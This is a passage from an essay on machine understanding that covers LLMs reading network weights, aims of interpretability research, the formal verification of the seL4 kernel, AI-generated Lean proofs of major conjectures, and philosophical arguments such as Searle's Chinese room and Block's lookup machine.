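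In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested the reading part with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image networks of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude every weight as plain text, with no tools or way to run the network. Claude was good at local arithmetic. For example, it worked out from a few stored averages that one network had stopped after about three training steps.

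Claude's account of what the networks were for depended heavily on which image collections are well known. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, and correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs together and the six animal outputs together. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude found the group of four in its new place but still named the outputs in the standard order, so it labelled cars and lorries as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one that recognised animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

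Most of these tests were single runs, and nobody could be expected to trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. They also don't refute the results of Takehi and colleagues, who used another model and often gave it tools. Ahmed mentions that language models specially trained to read weights, with code to do the arithmetic, can simulate small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But simulation only predicts what a network will do, which its makers could already find out by running it. Ahmed also points out that an AI can improve a network's score by searching for an edit that works. Anyone who relies on such an edit might know no more than before about how the network works.

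### What would count as success?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think the gap may widen as models grow. The aims they distinguish include an ambitious one, complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, and a pragmatic one, under which research is judged by whether it helps with particular safety problems. Nanda's team has moved towards the pragmatic aim. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that the team now tests its work on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

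Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in terms of prediction and control, which suits the pragmatic aim. But researchers can sometimes control a model without being able to explain much about it. For instance, they can average a model's activity over many texts about cats and then look for that pattern in new texts, without knowing what the model does with it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation of a network must compress what the network does, hold for new cases, and match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. By this standard, the Clock formula is a bad explanation of the Pizza network even if it always gives the right sum. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

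More than one explanation can meet their standard. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied networks that had learned the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring the explanation that is simpler, fits results nobody had when it was proposed, and can't easily be adjusted to fit whatever a researcher finds. Nanda and colleagues' account does well on the last criterion because the identities leave little room for adjustment. If the two multipliers for *k* = 14 had been 44.6 and 12, they would have counted against the account.

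A third group of researchers wants laws of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging that would predict broad quantities, such as how a network's error falls as its size and training data grow. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. Makers now choose many training settings by trial and error. With such a theory, they would understand their training procedure much better, but they might still not know why their model gave a particular answer, just as someone can know the gas laws without knowing where any molecule is.

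### Is there a short explanation to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to trace every mechanism in a neural network is a mistake. A model whose weights fill a terabyte, they argued, probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They considered AI a complex system like the weather, which people don't explain molecule by molecule. They also pointed to a decade of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. They recommended starting instead from patterns across the whole network that correspond to broad concepts.

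Other prominent researchers have had similar doubts. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in October 2024 that he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside them. He thought the obstacles were fundamental, though people might find interesting clues. He hoped instead to break the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* sets Cammarata's optimism beside a remark by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who helped found the field of interpretability, that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

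One reply is that networks generalise. A network that had only memorised its examples would be useless on new ones, so a useful network must have picked up regularities, and regularities make a short description possible. A further claim is that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and present it as a conjecture that must hold for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. The addition networks support it, but they are tiny and their task has a much neater mathematical structure than English. A description could also be shorter than a trillion weights and still be far too long for anyone to read.

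Hendrycks and Hiscott are most clearly right about a complete description of a model. A language model has to store a vast number of separate facts, such as that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, and no rule generates them. However, a person can explain how a dictionary works without memorizing it, by saying that the words are in alphabetical order. Similarly, researchers might explain how a model looks up a capital without listing the capitals.

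Simon and colleagues say that complexity, not opacity, stands in the way of a theory of deep learning, since makers can measure everything. They don't want their theory to describe everything, because a description as detailed as the network itself would be of little use. On this point they are close to the sceptics, who also want to work at a higher level. The two sides disagree about how much detail one can skip, and the answer probably depends on the question. To explain how a model adds two numbers, researchers need to find the parts that do the adding, and they can ignore the rest once they have shown that removing it makes no difference. To know that a model will never deceive its users, they would have to rule out that any of the unexplained parts could produce deception, even in a combination that has never yet occurred.

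## Can proof that a system is correct take the place of understanding it?

Engineers can sometimes rule out a fault in an ordinary program by writing its specification in a mathematical language and proving that the program meets it for every possible input. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether any given program meets its specification, but engineers can prove that a particular program does if they design it with the proof in mind. A program with such a proof is the strongest example in support of the claim that makers can understand a machine completely.

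### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It divides memory and processor time among the other programs, and a fault in it can crash them all. In 2009 an Australian research group, Trustworthy Systems, finished a correctness proof for a deliberately small kernel called seL4. The group says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line it covers. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years.

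The specification describes what the kernel should do with each request, such as passing a message from one program to another. The proof shows that, from any state the kernel can reach, the C code does only what the specification allows. To prove this, the researchers had to find invariants, facts that are true before every request and true again after it. One might be that every entry in a queue of waiting programs refers to a program that still exists. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, and that anyone can predict its behaviour from the specification without reading the C code. During the work, the researchers also found 144 faults in code that the team had already tested, most of them slips such as typing errors.

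An engineer who hears that Isabelle accepted the proof knows that the code meets its specification, but she doesn't yet know why, just as the boy in Pritchard's example doesn't know how the wiring started the fire. The researchers who found the invariants understand more, because each invariant is a reason why something can't go wrong. They gained that understanding along with the proof only because they had to write the proof themselves.

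### What the proof takes for granted

The first proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the compiler were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the kernel enforces its rules about what each program may access and that the binary code matches the C code, so users of those verified versions no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, stating the assumptions is useful in itself because people can then examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The seL4 project also lists places where faults could remain, including cache handling. The proofs don't cover what a program might learn from timing, the weakness behind Spectre.

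Even with perfect hardware, the specification might not describe what people want. Trustworthy Systems concedes that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't capture. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had made this his main objection to relying on such proofs. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), his address to a meeting of physicians about accidental nuclear war, took as its chief example an American system meant to detect Soviet missiles. In October 1960 the system reported a massive attack because its radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

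A proof that this system was correct would have compared the program with a specification based on the designers' model of the sky, which included missiles but not the moon. Smith argued that a proof can connect a program with a model, but not a model with the world. He therefore thought "correct" was a misleading word for what such proofs establish, which is that two descriptions are consistent. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents involving software, agrees with him about the source of the danger. The blogger egdaylight quotes her view that virtually all such accidents stem from unsafe requirements.

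Smith's objection would matter less if the specification were short enough for people to spot what is missing. The seL4 specification is about 4,900 lines long, not much shorter than the program itself. However, the researchers also proved things about the specification, such as that a program running on seL4 can't change memory it has no permission to change. If the specification had allowed this by mistake, the proof would have failed. Researchers can catch any mistake of this kind that somebody thinks to check for, but in 1960 nobody thought to check for the moon.

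### The quarrel over program proofs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, argued that attempts to prove programs correct would fail. Mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the theorem in other work, which exposes many mistakes. The three thought nobody would do this for a program proof, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a machine 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and predicted that this message would never appear for a large program in real use. They also argued that specifications are complicated and that programs keep changing.

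De Millo and his colleagues' prediction was wrong for seL4. They were right that few people would read the proof, but this matters less than they thought, because Isabelle catches the mistakes. Reviewers can concentrate on the specification and on Isabelle itself, which many other projects also use. But when mathematicians discuss a proof, they also learn why the theorem is true and which of its ideas they could use elsewhere, and they can't learn either from a checker's result. De Millo and his colleagues' point about change also still applies, since anyone who alters the kernel has to repair the proof.

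The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof can show only what a program does on an abstract machine, which by definition carries out every instruction perfectly. A chip in a physical computer may overheat or have a flaw, so experiments are needed to test whether the computer does the same, and no proof can guarantee what it will do. His article caused a furious exchange, and ten computer scientists protested that the journal should never have published it.

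Fetzer's argument is sound, but it is no reason to stop proving things about programs. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle calls the mathematical object a "program" and the thing that produces signals in a device "code", and argues that people who call verification impossible have confused the two. An engineer can prove that a bridge design will bear a load if the steel has a certain strength, and then test the steel. The seL4 researchers likewise state that their proof assumes the hardware works correctly. The distinction also means that a complete blueprint has to describe the actual chip, as Thompson's evolved circuit showed.

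### Trusting what nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity." A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. The seL4 proof was opaque to most of the kernel's users, but a determined user could read it. A global climate simulation may be essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody lives long enough to go through the arithmetic. A person can also fail to understand a process that isn't opaque to her, as did the clerk who carried out every step of the square-root program.

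If a process is essentially opaque, people need some other reason to trust its results. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's results if they come from a process that usually gives true ones, a view they call computational reliabilism. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: checks of the code and comparisons with measurements, tests of whether the results stay much the same after small changes in the assumptions, a history of success and failure with similar methods, and the judgement of experts. Most people trust weather forecasts on similar grounds.

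This is a good answer to Rosenberg's worry that people go from relying on computers to trusting them without justification. It works less well where failures are rare but terrible. Being 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million runs requires about three million runs without a failure. Those runs also have to resemble the ones to come. Testing a warning system only on moonless nights, for example, would not show how it responds to the moon.

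It can also be unclear whether a system's record applies to its current version. If a company updates its software every week, a user has to decide whether last year's results count for this week's version, and for that she needs to know something about what changed. Durán and Formanek can reply that expert judgement is on their list. But then their view is that people need some insight into a system to trust it, though much less than a complete account of the steps. That is more plausible than the view that they need none.

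A proof improves on a record of success because it covers every input, including the ones nobody has tried. But most people believe the proof because its checker has a record of success.

### The four-colour theorem

The gap between knowing and understanding is easier to see in mathematics, which has no hardware to fail and no outside conditions to overlook. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that if a map needing five colours contained one of these arrangements, it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. This means there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

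Many mathematicians disliked the proof. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that people also wanted to understand why it was true. He thought that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one means of doing so. A program later checked the whole argument, in about 60,000 lines, which removed any remaining doubt but did not provide the understanding Thurston said people wanted. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports interviews in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that the theorem still has no conceptually clear proof.

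### Believing an AI's proof

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems put many more mathematicians in this position within a few weeks. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with new results, some with code in Lean, the proof checker also used for busy beaver machines. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than a year and a half to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

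Mathematicians accept such proofs because a small part of Lean, its kernel, checks every step against a few logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written this kernel in several languages, so a mistake in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, also believes results that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is a better authority than most because anyone may run the check again, though that can take a powerful machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only after the company lent a computer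 with 96 processor cores.

He also explains that Lean checks only whether the code proves a certain statement, so somebody has to read the statement to see whether it is the intended one. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for whole numbers greater than 0 and any power *n* of 3 or more, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. The version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would do more harm, because Lean would accept the proof.

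This is Smith's problem again, but usually much smaller, because an expert can read a short statement in a minute. The problem grows with the number of definitions. To check one statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the building blocks of symmetry, an expert would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

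### What mathematicians gain from a proof they have not understood

People can do a lot with a theorem before they know why it is true. One of OpenAI's results in November disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six faces, a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. The conjecture was that, for every polyhedron, the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is at most some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. Huiberts wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate.

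She could still explain what follows from it. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints, traditionally moves along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. If even the shortest route can be enormously long, no method that moves this way can always be fast. Huiberts and others had already shown that a version that slightly shifts the constraints is fast, so she could now conclude that shifting them provably helps. She also saw that programmers need not worry, because practical versions of the method don't keep strictly to the edges, and the number of dimensions of the smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction is 1 followed by 10^19 zeros, according to an AI's estimate that she passes on.

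Huiberts therefore understands a good deal about why the theorem matters but nothing yet about why it is true. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) was also delighted with the result. In 2010 he had led an online collaboration that failed to settle the problem. He reports that a colleague is planning an online seminar for experts to study the new work.

Experts have already got further with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a fairly simple formula combines many yes-or-no variables into a number between 0 and 1, and that number varies enough, at least one variable must noticeably influence it, however many variables there are. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed in 2009 why this matters for quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after reading its data only a few times, a simple formula gives its chance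 of answering yes. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential variable, work out which remaining variable now has the most influence, and continue until the formula hardly varies. By then it can give the answer for most inputs, after only moderately more readings than the quantum computer needed.

In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that its system had found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he did not yet understand the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of them, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had written an exposition for everyone else. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita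 de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the same four had proved a special case of the conjecture's main consequence in August, so they were well prepared to see what was new in the proof.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, had a harder time with OpenAI's proof of it. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her complaint that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. To find out what one component of the argument guaranteed, she asked an OpenAI model, which put the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. She thought there might be another proof, built on a more natural construction, but that people had a lot to learn from this one.

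In interviews reported by HeadTopics, the mathematician Daniel Litt distinguished proofs that people can't follow because they are badly explained from proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that the Unique Games proof is at least partly badly explained, in which case AI can help. Litt said that a proof too complicated for anyone to follow may make mathematicians surer of something they already believed but would not change their lives much. Alex Kontorovich said he does mathematics to understand, and that if an AI gave him an enormous proof, he would ask it how it had solved the problem.

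De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want to keep the word "proof" for arguments that people can grasp and share, because someone who follows an argument herself doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. But a machine-checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, which is what people had been asking about the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and hundreds of papers had assumed that it was. De Toffoli and Duede say the proof lacks the understanding that Thurston found missing in the case of the four-colour theorem, and one can agree without denying that the theorem was proved.

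Aaronson described a different loss in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He wrote that mathematicians had been used to getting clues gradually, but old questions were now simply getting answers. Mathematicians had often come to understand a problem through those clues before anyone solved it. He expects that understanding the new solutions may take years.

### Making a proof easier to understand

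Stan Letovsky, who wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand programs, thinks the main obstacle to understanding a proof may be its length. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests measuring a proof by how much it adds to the library of ideas that mathematicians already share. An AI can make its proof needlessly hard to understand by spelling out the same pattern fifty times instead of naming it. Somebody could rewrite such a proof in familiar terms without changing what it proves, much as programmers tidy up code.

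A case from Eindhoven partly supports him. Six dancers, two in each of three colours, stand in a row and may only swap places with a neighbour. Tom Verhoeff wanted to prove that, for any number of dancers and colours, they can go through every arrangement and return to the start with only a few unavoidable detours. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) describes how he first worked out a proof of about 150 pages with AI, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again without seeing the old one. Within hours it had a proof of fewer than 30 pages, and the Lean code shrank from over 100,000 lines to about 35,000. The new proof was shorter because it used two new ideas, dividing the arrangements into orderly blocks and then linking the blocks. Removing repetitions from the old proof could not have produced it. A reader can remember those two ideas and try them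 on another problem, which would be hard to do with 150 pages of cases.

A readable explanation still has to explain the proof that was checked. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who studied only the paper would have learned an argument that Lean had not checked, and would still not know how the checked one works.

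## Can a system that only follows rules grasp why its answers are right?

The proof assistant Lean can check that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones, but hardly anyone would say that Lean understands the theorem. Aristotle thought that some people work in much the same way. In the first book of the *Metaphysics*, he contrasted master craftsmen, who know the reasons for what they do, with manual workers. He said the workers act without knowing what they are doing, as fire burns, except that fire burns by nature and the workers act from habit. He took the ability to teach as the sign that someone knows, and thought that only people who know the causes can teach.

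This is unfair to most workers, since a bricklayer usually knows why she staggers the joints, but it seems to fit computers better. In a rule-following system, explicit instructions fix every step, and they apply only to the form of the data, such as the shape of a symbol or a pattern of bits. Could such a system ever understand the reasons for what it does, as the master craftsman does?

### The Chinese room

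The best-known argument that it cannot comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story, so Searle imagined doing its work himself.

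1. He is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program.
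5. In time, the rules become so good and he becomes so practised that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of the stories. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand them either.

Searle also answers questions about English stories in the same room. To people outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program deals with the form of symbols, not their meaning.

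John Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines. He thought that something made of other materials might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays that role.

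Searle was writing about understanding a language, which is different from understanding why an answer is right. But the man in the room can't understand why his answers are right either, since he doesn't even know that the symbols he hands back are answers. The clerk who carried out the square-root program at least knew that she was working with numbers.

### Three replies to Searle

Defenders of the systems reply say that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stocks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised everything, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

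This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him can. But wholes often lack what their parts have, as when a factory that isn't fully automatic contains a machine that is. Searle's opponents can say that the memorised rules amount to a second mind, which uses the man's brain but doesn't share his knowledge. Searle replied that this Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows. If someone asked in Chinese why the customer didn't eat the hamburger, the answer would be that it was burnt.

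Both sides depend on intuition. Searle says it is "quite obvious" that he would understand nothing, and that he feels embarrassed even to answer the systems reply because it seems so implausible. His opponents' only evidence that the system understands is that it answers as if it did, and Searle says this begs the question.

His intuition is less reliable than it seems, because the story leaves out how much work the man would have to do. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each word needs about 100 billion multiplications per word. A man who did one a second, without sleeping, would take more than 3,000 years to produce a single word. Few people can have a reliable intuition about whether such a process would amount to understanding, though its length alone wouldn't make it so.

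The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of his symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more squiggles. As before, his ignorance shows that the robot doesn't understand only if the robot can't know anything he doesn't.

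In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every firing of the nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, though he could not say what this power consists in.

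Searle also remarked, correctly, that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a simulated adding machine does add, so some simulations do the thing they simulate. Much of the disagreement is about whether a simulation of understanding would actually understand.

### Carroll's tortoise

Two older puzzles about rules might seem to show that no machine could understand anything by following them. Lewis Carroll published one in 1895. In the dialogue by Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

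- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But the Tortoise won't accept Z, that the two sides are equal, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, with over a thousand steps in his notebook and several million to come.

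The usual lesson is that drawing a conclusion can't always mean accepting one more statement; at some point a person has to draw it. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the story to show that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

A computer can apply a rule without a second stored rule telling it to. The processor's circuits carry out each instruction directly. Similarly, given a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, Lean's kernel accepts the two together as a proof of Q, without a further premise that permits the step. If a machine or a person had to consult a rule before applying any rule, neither could ever start.

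Someone might object that Achilles *sees* that Z follows, while the processor merely goes on to the next step. If seeing this means accepting another statement, Achilles must still see that Z follows from the enlarged set of statements. If it means being ready to draw this conclusion and others like it, a machine can be ready too. If it is a conscious experience, the objection needs an argument about consciousness, which Carroll doesn't provide.

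His story suggests why a pupil who has accepted every line of an explanation may not understand it any better by accepting another. The same goes for a system that only stores the explanation as text.

### Following a rule and merely fitting it

The other puzzle, from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is what it takes to follow a rule rather than just fit it. A planet's path fits the law of gravitation, but the planet isn't following the law, because it can't make a mistake. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. He does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. His earlier numbers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4". The teacher could give him another rule for interpreting the first one, but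 the pupil might misinterpret that too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they count as obeying the rule or breaking it.

People seem to follow rules, while calculators seem only to produce results that fit them. In his notes on mathematics, Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine really calculates. He imagined one that came into existence by accident and works out 25 × 20 when an animal walks over its keys. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that a machine's physical make-up doesn't settle what it is supposed to do. Suppose a worn gear makes an adding machine lose 1 whenever it should carry. Someone could describe it as adding badly or as working out some other function perfectly, and the result is a mistake only because the specification calls for addition.

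However, Kripke used the same argument about people. A person has done only a limited number of sums, and her brain makes mistakes, so neither her past answers nor her brain seems to show that she means addition by "plus" and not some function that gives different answers for numbers she has never added. If she follows a rule because she belongs to a community whose members correct each other, a machine's wiring doesn't exclude it from such a community. A pocket calculator barely takes part in one, because it never withdraws an answer or challenges anyone else's, but some programs do both. So neither Carroll nor Wittgenstein gives a reason to think that people can understand through rules and machines can't.

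### Three ways to add

Three imaginary programs show more precisely what a rule-following system might lack.

The table adder stores the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, which takes a million entries. If someone enters 478 + 356, it finds the entry and prints 834. It has no entry for 1,000 + 1.

The carrying adder stores only the 100 sums of two single digits and the method children learn at school. For 478 + 356, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 makes 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1, and 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8. It can add numbers of any length if it has enough memory. Its answers also rely on shared entries, while the table stores each answer separately. A wrong entry in the table makes one answer wrong, but a wrong entry for 8 + 6 in the carrying adder would make 29,701 of the same million sums wrong.

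The deriving adder starts from what the digits stand for. The number 478 has 4 hundreds, 7 tens and 8 ones, and 356 has 3 hundreds, 5 tens and 6 ones. Together they make 7 hundreds, 12 tens and 14 ones. Ten ones are worth one ten, so the program can exchange ten of the 14 ones for a thirteenth ten, and then ten of the 13 tens for another hundred. It works out the carrying method from these exchanges and can print its reasoning.

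Now suppose someone asks for 356 + 245 in base seven, where the columns are worth 1, 7 and 49. The deriving adder works out that it should carry whenever a column reaches seven. It gets 6 + 5 = 11, which is one seven and 4 left over, then 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, which is one seven and 3 left over, and then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The answer is 634 in base seven, or 319 in base ten. The carrying adder would print 601, which is wrong in base seven.

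| What the program can do | Table | Carrying | Deriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add numbers up to 999 | yes | yes | yes |
| Add longer numbers | no | yes | yes |
| Give the reason why carrying works | no | no | yes |
| Work out what to do if the columns change value | no | no | yes |

The carrying adder gets its sums right for a good reason, but only its designer knows that reason. The deriving adder has most of the abilities that Hills requires for understanding why something is true. It also passes Aristotle's test, since it could teach a child both the method and why it works.

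A single success in base seven would be weak evidence, though. A programmer could give the carrying adder a setting for the base, and it would then get 634 without deriving anything. A better test would use columns that nobody had prepared the program for, such as days, hours and minutes, which carry at 24 and 60. One could also remove the derivation. If the program still adapted, the derivation was not what let it adapt. Experiments on current language models face the same problem, since a model may give a good explanation that had no part in producing its answer.

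A programmer could build the deriving adder out of rules by giving it a definition of what each numeral stands for, some laws of arithmetic and a procedure that searches for proofs. So if understanding why an answer is right is a set of abilities, a system that only follows rules can have it, at least for addition. Searle would disagree. He wrote that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and he would say that the numerals in the deriving adder stand for numbers only in the minds of its users.

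### A machine that looks up its conversation

Someone who tested the table adder and the carrying adder only on numbers up to 999 could not tell them apart by their answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used a much larger table to argue that intelligence can't consist only in what a system says or would say. He was arguing against a version of Turing's test under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

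Block imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of, say, an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

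Nobody could build this machine. If there were only two sensible ways to continue after each word, a conversation of 1,000 words could go in about 10^301 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was attacking a definition. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that somebody else is whispering to him.

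The list in Block's machine would include conversations in which the judge asks why carrying works and how to do it in base seven. The machine would give excellent answers, so explaining something in conversation isn't enough for understanding. How the system produces the explanation also matters. Unlike Searle, Block objected only to some kinds of internal process. He imagined Martians who talk and behave just as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and he thought it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent. His argument therefore doesn't count against the deriving adder.

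Daniel Dennett wrote of "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds, and there are good reasons for the mounds' shape, but no termite has those reasons in mind. The architect Antoni Gaudí, whose church in Barcelona looks rather like a termite mound, had reasons for his design and could explain them. Dennett thought computers had shown that arithmetic, too, needs no comprehension. He held that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of further competences. On his view, the deriving adder simply has more competences than the carrying adder, including some about the carrying method itself.

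People can have the experience of suddenly seeing why something is true and still be wrong, as many of Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered when they tried to explain a zipper. This is one reply to the objection that the account above leaves out that experience.

### Leibniz's mill

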